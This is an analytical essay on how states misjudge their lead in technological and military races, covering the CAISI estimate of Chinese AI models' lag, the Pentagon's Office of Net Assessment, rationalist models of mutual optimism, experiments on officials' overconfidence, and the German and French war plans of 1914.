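# Optimistic errors in assessing technological races, and what they imply for estimates of the US–China AI lead

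## What a net assessment is and how it can be wrong

States that compete over a new technology have to estimate how far ahead or behind they are, and these estimates can differ widely. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that its trained parameters are public and others can run it. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that are not public. An American official could conclude that the lead was nearly gone or that it was most of a year, depending on which estimate they trusted.

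Judgements of this kind belong to net assessment, which compares one's own strength with a rival's, allowing for how each will act and change. An intelligence report usually describes only the rival, but a net assessment also covers one's own forces, including their weaknesses. In its historical list of senior officials, the Department of Defense (2026) defines the task as comparing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries. CAISI's estimate of eight months is only one part of such an assessment, because CAISI evaluated only the models, not what either country will do next.

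### Andrew Marshall's office

The practice got its name and institutional form in Washington in the early 1970s. Andrew Marshall, an analyst who had spent two decades at RAND, was then working for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff. *Program for National Net Assessment* (Kissinger, 1973) relayed the president's order for a group under the head of the council's Net Assessment Group to work out how a national programme should run, and set a deadline of 15 May. By November Marshall had moved to the Pentagon as the first Director of Net Assessment. He held the post until January 2015 and, according to War on the Rocks, advised 13 secretaries of defense.

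Marshall's Office of Net Assessment had only a dozen or so staff and a research budget of about $20 million, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). It commanded no forces and ran no weapons programmes, so its influence depended on whether the defence secretary of the day wanted to listen (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on him in the early 2000s.

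An early dispute shows what the office added. Kissinger was pessimistic about the contest with the Soviet Union. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary who brought Marshall to the Pentagon, thought the United States was stronger and the Soviet Union weaker than Kissinger did, and Marshall agreed. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Hidden Hand Behind American Foreign Policy*, Marshall's analysis suggested that military spending burdened the Soviet economy far more than the CIA would admit, which meant that time favoured the Americans. The CIA held to its lower figure until the end of the Cold War. A count of Soviet forces leaves out this economic burden. Critics complained that this was the intelligence agencies' work, but Schlesinger, Kissinger and President Nixon all disagreed.

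On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the office's "disestablishment". His memo, published by Breaking Defense in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), reassigned the staff and cancelled the related contracts. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the department meant to rebuild the office around the department's strategic priorities, but that its spokesman did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (Yang, 2025) argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term concerns, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely. Hegseth restored the office that October in a downgraded form with a smaller budget. The department's June 2026 list of officials still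 includes the directorship under former and disestablished positions, and shows no director after James Baker, whose term ended on the day of the order.

### One question, three judgements

To act on an estimate of how far ahead its country is, a government needs three judgements: about the country's own lead, about the rival's capability and speed, and about the country's control over the new technology. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

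A lead, or a lag for the side behind, can be measured in time (eight months), performance (points on a test) or quantity (forty missiles against four). These measures do not convert neatly into one another. For example, a country with ten times as many missiles as its rival has only a short lead in time if the rival's missile factories are about to open.

A state can also misjudge its lead by misjudging its own capabilities, even if it assesses its rivals correctly. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, collects American examples. In 1966 Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of Nike-X, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors against ballistic missiles. The programme that grew out of it opened one operational site, in 1975, and shut it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could handle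 a large attack. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and gave up in 2021. The barrels wore out fast, and ships had too little electrical power to spare.

A net assessment includes the rival's capability because a lead is one's own level minus the rival's. An analyst who overstates both sides by six months will get the lead right but misjudge what each side, including the rival, can do. How fast each side is advancing matters as much as its current level. A twelve-month lead disappears in three years if the rival gains one month every quarter, so a government that knows only the size of the lead cannot tell whether it has time to be careful.

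Control is a separate judgement about whether the technology will do what its makers intend, whether they can keep it from others, and whether they can live with the consequences once others have it too. The Pentagon's definition does not cover control, since it compares one country's capabilities with another's. A state could know its lead to the month and still be badly wrong about control. This omission matters little for a better rifle but a great deal for nuclear weapons, or for AI systems that act on their own, because these can harm their owner even when no rival is close.

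### Optimistic and alarmist errors

An optimistic error is a judgement that makes one's own position or control look better than it is. Underrating a rival counts as optimistic because it makes one's own relative position look better. An alarmist error makes a rival look stronger than it is, or one's own position look worse. Both terms describe only the direction of the mistake, not how excusable it was.

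Some of the most famous American misjudgements of the twentieth century were alarmist. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts two of them. In the late 1950s leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but the 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. Earlier, fear of a German atomic bomb had drawn many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, although the German leadership decided against an all-out programme in June 1942. The article also cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a state could fake advances in AI fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily pursuing something that may not be achievable.

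A state that overestimates its rival can also overestimate itself. The Bulletin argues that the American crash programmes to build missiles and the atomic bomb both did harm that their supporters had not wanted. The rush for missiles brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to decide how to answer a warning of attack, and the Manhattan Project produced secrets that Soviet spies could steal, which sped up the Soviet bomb. Those who pressed for the missiles made an alarmist error by overestimating the Soviet Union. If they also expected to manage the race that followed, they made an optimistic error in the same decision by overestimating their own control.

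That "if" needs evidence, because somebody might have foreseen the shorter warning times and accepted them for the sake of deterrence, which would be a hard choice rather than an error of judgement. The Bulletin reports that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, and in the missile case the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, came to regard their part as the greatest mistake of their lives. Their regret shows what they thought afterwards. To show that they were too optimistic about control, one would need to know what they expected at the time.

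When the two errors occur together, they push policy in the same direction. Overrating a rival makes a crash programme look necessary, and overrating control makes it look safe. Each error makes the other more dangerous, but a single score for "optimism" would let them cancel out, so each of the three judgements needs its own score.

### Scoring an estimate fairly

Judging past assessments in hindsight is unreliable without some rules, the simplest of which is to hold people to what they said. Resor made a claim about engineering. He told Congress that the major problems were solved and that there was a "high probability" of meeting the design objectives. The site that opened in 1975 and shut within months belonged to Safeguard, a later programme with the narrower task of defending American missile silos. Its closure is strong evidence against the belief that missile defence would soon be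 worth its price, but weaker evidence against Resor's claim, because he was describing an earlier design and did not promise that the system would be worth having.

A fair judgement of an assessment also depends on what the assessor could have known. According to the Bulletin, the scientists of 1942 were "surely right" to press for a bomb, given how little they could learn about the German programme. The missile gap is harder to excuse, because the US Army and Navy dissented from the alarming estimates at the time and policy makers set their objections aside. Both errors were alarmist, but the government had access to a better estimate only in the missile case. The test must include what a government could have found out with reasonable effort, because otherwise it would reward governments that deliberately avoided finding out.

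Judging an assessment also requires knowing how sure the assessor claimed to be. CAISI gives a 95 per cent interval for each model's overall capability score but none for the eight-month lag, so if the true lag were six months, or ten, nobody could say whether the estimate had failed. A range for the lag would make this possible to judge. For events that either happen or do not, the assessor can state a probability instead. Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives a rival a 20 per cent chance of testing a new weapon within five years, the score is (0.2 − 0)², or 0.04, if no test comes, and (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if one does.

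One bad score proves little, however, because events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Only the average over many forecasts separates good judgement from luck. Historical estimates are rarely precise enough to score at all. Resor's "high probability" might have meant 70 per cent or 95 per cent, and if the objectives were missed, the penalty would be 0.49 in the first case and about 0.90 in the second.

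A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was bad, because people act on small chances when the stakes are large. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1942 there was a one-in-ten chance that Germany would have a bomb before the war ended. The Bulletin puts the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. At odds of one in ten, insurance is worth buying if it prevents a loss more than ten times its price, which here is about 4 per cent of a year's output, counting only the 1944 cost. A German monopoly of atomic weapons would surely have done more damage than that. On these numbers, the most likely result was always that Germany would not get a bomb, so its failure to get one does not count against the decision to pursue the project. This calculation leaves out the harm of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and how large that harm looked in 1942 depended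 on the judgement about control.

The same caution applies to good outcomes. The Hudson Institute calls Marshall's view of the Soviet economy "prescient", and the Soviet collapse fits it, but a country can collapse for many reasons. A fair verdict on Marshall and the CIA would depend on the evidence each had about Soviet spending when they disagreed. Warnings are even harder to judge, because they change what happens next. If a government fears falling behind, builds quickly and stays ahead, its fear will later look foolish even if it was sound. The missile gap claim doesn't have this problem, because the experts had said the Soviet Union was already ahead, and the 1961 estimate was a count of the missiles in place.

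Finally, the well-known cases are not a fair sample. Historians and journalists write about estimates that ended in disaster or embarrassment, and rarely about those that were roughly right. Lin, whose subject is excessive optimism, does include a large success. The precision weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that the United States developed in the 1970s and 1980s helped its coalition win the 1991 ground war against Iraq in 100 hours. Anyone who had called that programme overconfident in 1980 would have been wrong. Selection can also favour successes. When CNAS defended Marshall's office a few weeks after it closed, it led with the office's early recognition that China would rise as a military challenger. An advocate has little reason to list the forecasts that failed.

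A collection of failures can show how each error came about, but not how common such errors are. It can also make an irrelevant circumstance look like a cause. For example, secrecy surrounded the German atomic project and the Soviet missile force, and others misjudged both. But secrecy explains very little about those mistakes if governments were just as secretive in the cases where their rivals judged them correctly.

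## Why states overrate their chances: the main explanations and the experiments

Most theories of why states overrate themselves come from the study of war, because a war eventually tests both sides' estimates, which a peaceful arms race may never do. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both agreed on who would win, the weaker could give way and both would avoid the losses of war. Blainey blamed the disagreement on national moods, such as patriotic fervour, and on leaders' habit of surrounding themselves with yes-men, rather than on evidence.

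### A disagreement that rules out a deal

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they could divide in any proportion. Each would lose 0.1 in a war, whoever won. A rates its chance of winning at 0.7, so it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and will accept no less than that in a deal. B rates its chance at 0.6, so it demands at least 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. At least one country must be overrating its chance, because their true chances add up to 1 and their estimates add up to 1.3.

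Optimism alone does not rule out a deal. If p and r are the two sides' estimates of their own chances, and c and d are their costs, no deal exists when their excess optimism, p + r − 1, is greater than c + d. In the example, the excess optimism is 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. Had B rated its chance at 0.45, it would have settled for 0.35, leaving 0.05 to bargain over. Costs are measured relative to the value of the prize, so when a vital interest is at stake, even a terrible war can have low relative costs, and a small disagreement about the odds is enough to prevent a deal. With costs of 0.05 each, B's estimate of 0.45 would rule out a deal, even though B would think it more likely to lose than win.

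### Secrets and bluffs

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how sensible leaders could reach such incompatible estimates. National pride might bias them. Analysts with identical facts might reach different conclusions because the outcome of a battle with new weapons and tactics is too complex to work out. Or each government might know things the other does not, such as the quality of its troops or what its allies will do. Only the last explanation is compatible with strict rationality, since perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability.

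Secrets cannot be the whole explanation, however, because each government knows that the other has secrets too, and both would gain by sharing what they know and settling. Fearon argues that they don't because each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and revealing its real plans would make them easier to defeat. Statements alone are therefore hard to believe, and a state that wants to be believed has to do something a bluffing state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, which can itself bring war closer.

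Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how far a decade of reform had improved their own army. They would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan could not reveal the plans behind its confidence without helping Russia counter them.

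Secrecy may not have been the only cause of the Russian error. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, found that many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. Nish suggests that Japanese concealment may have encouraged this contempt, but prejudice could also have produced it. The British, as Japan's new allies, knew better, so the evidence was available to at least some people outside Japan.

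### Whether rational states could fight from mutual optimism

If each side knows that the other has secrets, it can also learn something from the other's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that because of this inference, fully rational states would not fight out of mutual optimism alone. They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, neither wins anything, but both still pay the fee. If either refuses to play, nobody pays anything.

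A naive Alice would play on a 4, 5 or 6, because those numbers beat the average roll. But Bob will reason the same way and play only on a 4 or more. If he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should refuse to play with it, and so should Bob. A willing opponent must then have at least a 5, so a 5 isn't good enough either. A player with a 6 would face only another 6, tie and lose the fee. So neither player agrees to play, whatever the roll.

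The general proof replaces the dice with any private information about a war. War is public, so when it is about to start, both sides know they are in one of the circumstances that lead to war. A fights only if, on average across these circumstances, its chance of winning is at least its share under a settlement plus its cost of war, and the same holds for B. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares, so adding the two conditions would require 1 to be at least 1 plus both sides' costs, which is impossible. In the earlier example, A should lower its estimate of 0.7 when it sees that B is ready to fight, and B should likewise lower its estimate of 0.6.

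The proof assumes that both sides start from the same prior beliefs and that either can choose a settlement instead of war. Fey and Ramsay show that the result still holds for leaders who ignore some bad news, but can fail if a leader has ruled out the truth altogether or if the two sides interpret the same evidence using different assumptions. Real governments often differ in their assumptions, so the result is more useful for narrowing the possible causes of mutual optimism than as reassurance about war.

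In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reject Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either state can choose a settlement on its own, because it lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They give an example in which neither state has private information. The two states are equally strong and could each get 0.25 from war, while the settlement on offer gives one 0.8 and the other 0.2. The state that gets 0.2 would do better by attacking, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because its opponent can choose the settlement. This veto produces peace whatever either side believes.

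Their own explanation is that a hopeful state gambles on a low offer. Suppose D is dissatisfied and wants a larger share from S. D would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war again lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong D therefore accepts nothing below 0.6, whereas a weak D accepts 0.3. If S offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when D is weak, but when D is strong they fight and S gets only 0.2. The low offer is better on average if S thinks the chance that D is strong is below 0.6. If S puts that chance at 0.3, it expects 0.55 from the low offer, so it accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. In this model war happens only when S is hopeful and D is in fact strong, that is, when both are optimistic.

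Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of model. Once D refuses the low offer, they argued, S knows that D is strong and would gladly concede 0.6, so war starts only because the model gives S no chance to make a new offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if D can have more than two levels of strength, S can stay optimistic even after a refusal. They add that if S could reopen talks whenever D chose war, D could never fight without S's consent, and S would never have to concede anything. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then argued that in a wide range of models where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

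Much of this dispute is about what to call mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar have the better case on crises, since a state can usually attack whether or not its opponent wants to keep talking. But if three in ten opponents really are strong, the estimate made by S in their model is correct, and war still follows three times in ten. Over many cases the mistakes of rational states should cancel out. A historian who studied only the wars would still find S too hopeful every time, because there is no war when S hopes that D is weak and is right. Some of the optimism in histories of war may come from this selection. If states are still too optimistic on average when their correct guesses are counted too, the cause must lie in how people or organisations judge.

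### Experiments on confidence

The political scientist Dominic Johnson looks for that cause in psychology. Most people exaggerate their abilities, their control over events and their safety from risk, tendencies that psychologists call positive illusions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) adds that groups, organisations and states seem to make these illusions worse, and uses a computer simulation of competing states to suggest why they might last. In the simulation, a state that attacked only when it saw an overwhelming advantage passed up many fights that it would have won, and overconfidence corrected for this. The result shows that overconfidence could benefit states under some rules of conflict, but not that modern governments became overconfident this way.

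*Overconfidence in Wargames*, a 2006 experiment by Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, directly tested whether overconfidence is linked to aggression. About 200 volunteers played a computer wargame in pairs, each as the leader of a fictional country in a dispute with the other. Before playing, they predicted their rank among all the players, from 1 (best) to 200 (worst). Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but players on average ranked themselves better than that. More overconfident players were more likely to attack, and men were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women. Testosterone was correlated with expectations of success across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the experiment could not separate the hormone's effect from that of other differences between the sexes.

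The researchers measured the players' confidence rather than assigning it, so aggression may have produced the high hopes, not the other way round. The volunteers also had no armies, no advisers and little to lose. An official who has spent a career on such questions might do better, but until recently there was little evidence about officials.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Participants estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and made 63,130 judgements in total. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 or 58 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were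 wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.280. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250 and beaten 68 per cent of them. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had made every judgement less confidently. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 in the control group. Such a quick gain suggests that much of the problem is lack of feedback, since few officials ever see how their estimates turned out.

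Being too certain is different from being too hopeful, because an official can also be too certain that a rival is ahead. Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are asked about is true. In one pair of questions, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers summed to 110 per cent instead of 100. This bias makes two rival governments too hopeful if each asks "Will we win?", but too fearful if they ask "Is the enemy building a bomb?" In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq's imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium and concluded that they were, when the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

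An optimistic bias of ten points would not by itself have stopped A and B from settling, because their estimates would add up to 1.1 (110 per cent), and the excess of 0.1 is less than the war costs of 0.2. But 110 per cent is an average over many officials and questions, and a deal can fail if the few people in charge are much more optimistic than that.

These were quick answers to a survey, and considered assessments can be better. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates of nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved over time. These findings show that an organisation can correct the habits of its members, or overcorrect them. The survey is still relevant because leaders often decide on intuition. Friedman's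 example is the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq after little systematic study of the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

### Military interests and civilian control

Organisations can also add their own errors. Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), and Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), argued that armed services tend to exaggerate how well attacking will work, because an offensive strategy justifies larger forces and more prestige and lets officers carry out their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. Both drew heavily on the European war plans of 1914. Snyder also argued that, self-interest aside, planners who believe only a quick victory can save their country find it hard to conclude that such a victory is impossible.

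Van Evera's *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (2002) extended the argument to organisations in general. Honest evaluation threatens the jobs and standing of the people who run a policy, so they withhold resources from the evaluators or silence them. An organisation can therefore hold a false belief for years even if most of its members are not lying and have not thought about it much.

Military interests sometimes encourage pessimism or caution. A service that wants a larger budget has reason to make the enemy look strong, and one that expects to suffer the casualties may advise against fighting. In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts found that American commanders were generally no keener than civilian advisers to use force, although they wanted to use more of it once a war had started. Friedman's survey found overconfidence among both soldiers and civilians.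 If armed services do judge some questions worse than civilians, the reason is probably what they stand to gain and who can correct them, rather than the sort of people who join.

Risa Brooks, in *Shaping Strategy* (2008), found that strategic assessment was worst where political and military leaders disagreed sharply and neither side dominated, because each then withheld information from the other to protect its position. In Egypt before the war of 1967, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer controlled the army largely independently of President Nasser and promoted officers for their loyalty. Nasser entered the crisis with Israel without a reliable picture of his own forces, and Israel defeated them within days. Under Anwar Sadat, who brought the army under his control, Egypt assessed its options much more carefully before the war of 1973. But civilian control does not guarantee good assessment,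 since a leader who dominates the generals can also deter them from giving the unwelcome advice that would correct the leader's errors.

### Seven conditions, and the direction of error each predicts

We can infer from these theories that seven conditions make a bad estimate more likely, in an arms race as well as in a war. Most of them can produce either an optimistic or an alarmist error.

| Condition | Optimistic error likely when | Alarmist error likely when |
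|---|---|---|
| **Hidden evidence**: assessors cannot observe the rival's work, or observe it late | the rival conceals its progress | the rival bluffs, or assessors fill the gaps with the worst case |
| **Interested assessor**: whoever makes the estimate gains if it comes out a certain way | the assessor wants approval for a war or a programme | the assessor wants money to match the rival |
| **No outside check**: nobody independent sees the evidence and can dispute the estimate | insiders already share a hopeful view | insiders already share a fearful view |
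| **Proxy measure**: something countable, such as ore, missiles or test scores, stands for capability | the count misses a rival's strengths or one's own weaknesses | the count misses a rival's weaknesses or one's own strengths |
| **Mirror-imaging**: the assessor assumes that the rival will reason, build or organise as the assessor would | the rival finds a quicker way | the rival is less able or less interested |
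| **Closing window**: leaders believe that their position will soon worsen, which makes acting now look better | they judge their chances if they act now | they judge the future if they wait |
| **No trial in advance**: nobody can test the judgement before relying on it | the judgement is about one's own plan or control | the judgement is about a rival's untried weapon |

Because the conditions can lead to errors in either direction, they could be made to fit any error after the event. A fair test requires predicting the direction from facts available beforehand, such as what the assessor stood to gain or what a count left out. This is fairly easy when the assessor has a stake in the result. Stanley Resor, for example, vouched for the Nike-X missile defence while heading the service that was developing it.

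In Fearon's account, states' secrets and bluffs hide evidence. This makes an estimate less certain without biasing it in either direction, and a careful assessor would respond by giving a wider range. The bias comes from whatever assessors use in place of the missing evidence. Brooks and Van Evera argue that an outside check would catch some of these errors. The lack of a check doesn't create errors, but it lets existing ones survive, and Friedman notes that discussion among people who already agree can make their views more extreme.

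Analysts use proxy measures because nobody can calculate a country's whole military or technical strength. Fearon lists this complexity among the sources of conflicting estimates. Mirror-imaging substitutes for knowledge of how the rival thinks. Alice relies on it even in the dice game, where she can infer a high roll from Bob's willingness to play only because she assumes that he reasons as she does. If Bob plays on every roll, his willingness is not evidence of a high one.

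Fearon also explains why a closing window can lead to war even when leaders judge the present correctly. A rising state cannot bind itself to a promise not to use its future strength against a declining one, so the declining state may prefer to fight early. Leaders err when they exaggerate the coming decline, which is alarmist, and then overrate their chances if they act now, which is optimistic. Snyder's planners, who needed a quick victory to be possible, overrated their chances because they believed in the coming decline.

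The lack of a trial most clearly leads to optimism when a state judges its own plans or its control over a technology. Planners know what they intend to happen in much more detail than what might go wrong, and positive illusions include an exaggerated sense of control. Without a trial, nothing corrects these errors in time. Armies can rehearse parts of a war plan in manoeuvres, but colleagues play the enemy, and nobody can rehearse how a real enemy and its allies will respond.

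## The war plans of 1914

In August 1914 Germany and France each went to war with a plan of attack that its general staff had refined for years. Both attacks had failed by mid-September. Both staffs had studied modern weapons closely, so ignorance of those weapons cannot explain the failures.

### What the staffs expected of railways, guns and mass armies

Conscription gave the continental powers armies of millions. Every year each army trained a new class of young men and sent them home as reservists, whom it could recall when war threatened. Railways then carried them to the frontier. In August 1914 Germany ran a train across the Rhine at Cologne about every ten minutes for more than two weeks. A state could strike with most of its strength within weeks, and every general staff worried that the enemy would be ready first. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*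 (Van Evera, 1984) quotes Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warning the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

Quick-firing artillery seemed to help the attacker too. The French 75-millimetre field gun absorbed its own recoil, so the crew did not have to re-aim after each shot and could fire about fifteen shells a minute. The staffs expected such guns to keep the defenders' heads down while the infantry advanced. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander-in-chief, offered a proof that faster rifles and machine guns favoured attack. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

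The arithmetic is right, but the attackers fire two-thirds of the bullets with either weapon. The faster weapon makes crossing open ground more dangerous. If the crossing takes five minutes, the defenders fire 5,000 bullets with the slow weapon, or 2.5 per attacker, and 50,000 with the fast one, or 25 per attacker. The attackers can fire more too, but they can hardly shoot while running, and their targets are behind earth banks. Railways had a similar drawback for attackers. They took an attacking army only as far as the frontier, and beyond it the troops walked, while the defender could still move reserves by train.

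German officers understood how destructive the new weapons were. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (International Encyclopedia of the First World War, 2021) reports that they concluded a war so terrible had to be short, and that only the most powerful and rapid offensive could make it short. The Prussian War Ministry added that modern economies were too fragile for a long struggle, so whoever lost the opening phase would give up. The first argument gives a reason to want a quick victory but no evidence that one was likely.

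### Germany's forty days

Germany expected to fight France in the west and Russia in the east, but was not strong enough to attack both at once. In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, the retiring chief of the General Staff, wrote a memorandum for his successor. Under his plan, the German armies would march through Belgium and the Netherlands, go round the French fortresses, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilisation, and then turn east against Russia.

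His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the basic plan but dropped the invasion of the Netherlands, because a neutral neighbour could serve as a "windpipe" for a blockaded Germany. As a result, some 600,000 men had to squeeze through a narrow gap near Aachen, and Germany had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise in the first days. In December 1911 Moltke explained that Germany should attack France first because France had few reserves of men and would hardly be able to go on after losing the first great battles, whereas Russia could retreat into its interior and drag the war out.

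The plan depended on Germany destroying the French army before Russia could seriously threaten the German east. This required both a quick German victory and a slow Russian advance. A planner who thought each was 70 per cent likely and independent of the other should have given the plan a 49 per cent chance.

When Schlieffen wrote, he could safely assume that Russia would mobilise slowly, because it had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. From about 1910, however, German intelligence could see that Russia was able to mobilise faster. Moltke improved the defences of East Prussia but did not replace the plan. In April 1913 he dropped the only alternative, a deployment of the main army in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without attacking France first. The staff never worked out the second half of Schlieffen's plan, the campaign against Russia.

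Some historians doubt that the scheme was ever a war plan. Zuber, in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, argues that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to get a much larger army, since it used 24 "ghost divisions" that did not exist. In Zuber's view, Schlieffen really meant to use the railways to counterattack one enemy and then the other. Most specialists have rejected this. Even if Zuber were right about 1905, Moltke's papers show what Germany intended by 1914. In December 1912 he told the chancellor that an offensive against France would have to violate Belgian neutrality.

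### Plan XVII

The French plan, which Joffre introduced in 1913, was less specific about what would happen after the armies assembled. Joffre later called it a plan of "concentration", with no fixed idea except to attack with all his forces. It placed most of the French army along the eastern frontier, ready to advance into Lorraine and, if the Germans came through Belgium, into the Ardennes.

Plan XVII relied on a determined French attack breaking the German line. French officers trusted morale to overcome firepower and thought that attacking raised morale. The French army also did not trust its own reservists in the front line and expected Germany to hold its reservists back too. Germany would then have too few troops to march deep into Belgium and still be strong in the centre, where the French meant to strike.

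This guess was understandable, since two successive Prussian war ministers also feared that reserve troops would dilute the army's quality. But Schlieffen had called for more reserve formations because he could not get the larger standing army he wanted. In 1914 Germany put reserve corps into the front line from the start.

### August and September 1914

Russia had promised France to attack by the fifteenth day of its mobilisation. Its First Army crossed into East Prussia on 17 August, the eighteenth day, although German planners had counted on having about six weeks before Russia attacked. On 20 August it repulsed the German Eighth Army at Gumbinnen. Moltke dismissed the Eighth Army's commander, who wanted to retreat behind the Vistula, and sent two corps east from the offensive in France. Between 26 and 30 August the Eighth Army, whose task was only to protect the eastern provinces, surrounded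 the Russian Second Army near Tannenberg and took about 92,000 prisoners. The two corps arrived too late to affect the battle. Russian troops had thus attacked sooner than the German plan allowed for and fought less effectively than Moltke had feared.

The French attack in Lorraine collapsed on 20 August at Morhange and Sarrebourg. On 22 August French armies advanced into the Ardennes, where they expected a weak German centre and found a strong one. About 27,000 French soldiers died that day, the deadliest in the French army's history. By the end of the month France had suffered more than 200,000 casualties, including about 75,000 dead.

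Germany's first day of mobilisation was 2 August, so the fortieth fell on 10 September. By early September the German right wing was close to Paris, but its men had marched more than 20 kilometres a day for weeks, and some were over 100 kilometres ahead of the last usable railway. Joffre meanwhile moved troops by train from his eastern flank to the Paris area and formed a new army on the German flank. He counterattacked along the river Marne, and on 9 September, the thirty-ninth day, the German right wing began to retreat. The encyclopedia attributes the failure to exhaustion, too few divisions and poor communication.

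The Germans stopped at the river Aisne in mid-September and dug in, and French and British attacks failed to dislodge them. By late November, trenches ran from the Swiss border to the North Sea. Armies later tried many ways to break this line, including poison gas. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, the methods that finally worked in the last year of the war relied on weapons that did not exist in 1914, and might have failed against armies not already worn down by years of trench warfare.

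### What the planners could have known

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, had predicted much of this in *The Future of War*, a six-volume study published in 1898. He concluded from the range and rate of fire of modern rifles and artillery that soldiers would have to dig in, making a spade as necessary as a rifle, and that attackers would lose too many men for either side to win decisively. He expected the war to drag on until hunger, bankruptcy or revolution ended it. Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918 fit that description quite well.

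Bloch was wrong on other points. He believed that war between great powers had become practically impossible because it would ruin everyone who tried it, and he underestimated how long industrial states could feed and pay for their armies. His military forecast was far better than the staffs', but a general in 1900 would have had some reason to dismiss him as a civilian with a case to make against war.

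That excuse was weaker after 1905. In Manchuria the Russian and Japanese armies fought with machine guns, barbed wire and trenches while European observers watched. Japan had nearly 60,000 men killed or wounded taking the fortress of Port Arthur, which held out for about five months. But the attackers won both the siege and the war. German officers concluded that an offensive could succeed if the army accepted the losses, and they added heavy artillery to deal with fortified positions. Their response suggests that they studied the war carefully and drew the lesson that suited their plans, whereas Van Evera says that Europeans largely overlooked its lessons.

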